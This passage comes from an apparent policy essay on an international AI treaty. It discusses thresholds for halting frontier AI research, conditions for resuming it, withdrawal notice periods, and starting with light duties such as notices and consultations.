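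A threshold such as 95 per cent could reassure both rivals that few outsiders would be free to overtake them, but it might also keep the treaty from taking effect for years. Because countries are building data centres quickly, the drafters would have to fix the shares in advance, as Kyoto's did. The estimate is also flawed as a legal measure because it counts only known clusters and assigns each to the country where it stands, even if the company using it is based elsewhere.

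### When the limits end and who may leave

Once research has stopped, the states need a rule for letting it resume. Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing a limit on the computing power used in training by four criteria. From most to least important, these are whether a condition tracks the real danger, how much freedom it leaves governments, whether they can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

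| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks danger | Leaves freedom | Verifiable | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety rates best on the most important criterion, but it is hard to define. One possible condition is that nobody can make a capable model produce harmful answers. Finke cites a public trial in which several testers defeated a model's safeguards on all ten test cases within five days. An absence of incidents is easier to verify, though someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

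Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions, subject to the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This default favours a government that wants the limits gone, since it only has to refuse every proposal. Five years may be reasonable under this plan, because the limits would apply from the first day. A dormant clause imposes no limits until the milestone, so its parties should settle the conditions for resuming research before then, while they have time.

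Finke's plan also lets a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur. The notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to rival the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so members that gave notice at once could be free of the limit by the time the outsider finished building. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

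In the example clause, the same notice period could let a state withdraw before the trigger occurs. If its leading developer's AI-led share were 26 per cent when the state gave notice and grew steadily, the share would be about 43 per cent when the notice expired, and the duty to stop would never apply to that state. The landmine convention keeps a state bound if it is at war when its notice expires. An AI treaty could similarly keep a departing state bound if its developers were already close to the milestone, and could start the panel's review as soon as the state gave notice.

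### Starting with the light duties

The most serious objection to a milestone clause is that rivals would not sign it. Each would be promising to halt important research whenever a panel it did not control declared that the milestone had been reached, a judgment which might be mistaken. The United States would not promise automatic military help even to its NATO allies.

Supporters can reply that the first duties can be light. A low threshold, confirmed by either indicator, could require the states to notify each other and consult. A higher threshold could open research records to the panel's third member. Only the highest, confirmed by both indicators and a positive finding, would stop any research. Governments have accepted the lighter duties before, in the nuclear convention and in NATO's Article 4. Competing companies have also begun to share some data without a treaty. After OpenAI published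 its loss curve in November 2026, Anthropic responded with its own, although Kaplan notes that labs rarely release such data. Both companies are American, so this is only weak evidence about what rival states would share.

Even light duties can meet resistance. The United States rejected the amended health regulations even though WHO's recommendations are not binding, and opening research records would worry companies much more than a telephone call between governments would. It would be sensible to begin with notices and consultations, and to give the panel access to records only after the states have agreed on how to protect them. The example clause would have to change, because it gives the panel full access from the start.

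Notices and consultations would give each state some warning of the other's progress, even though they would not slow AI research and the consultations might end as inconclusively as the meetings about biological weapons. They would also let the panel find out how often its indicators were wrong before a mistake could halt anyone's research.
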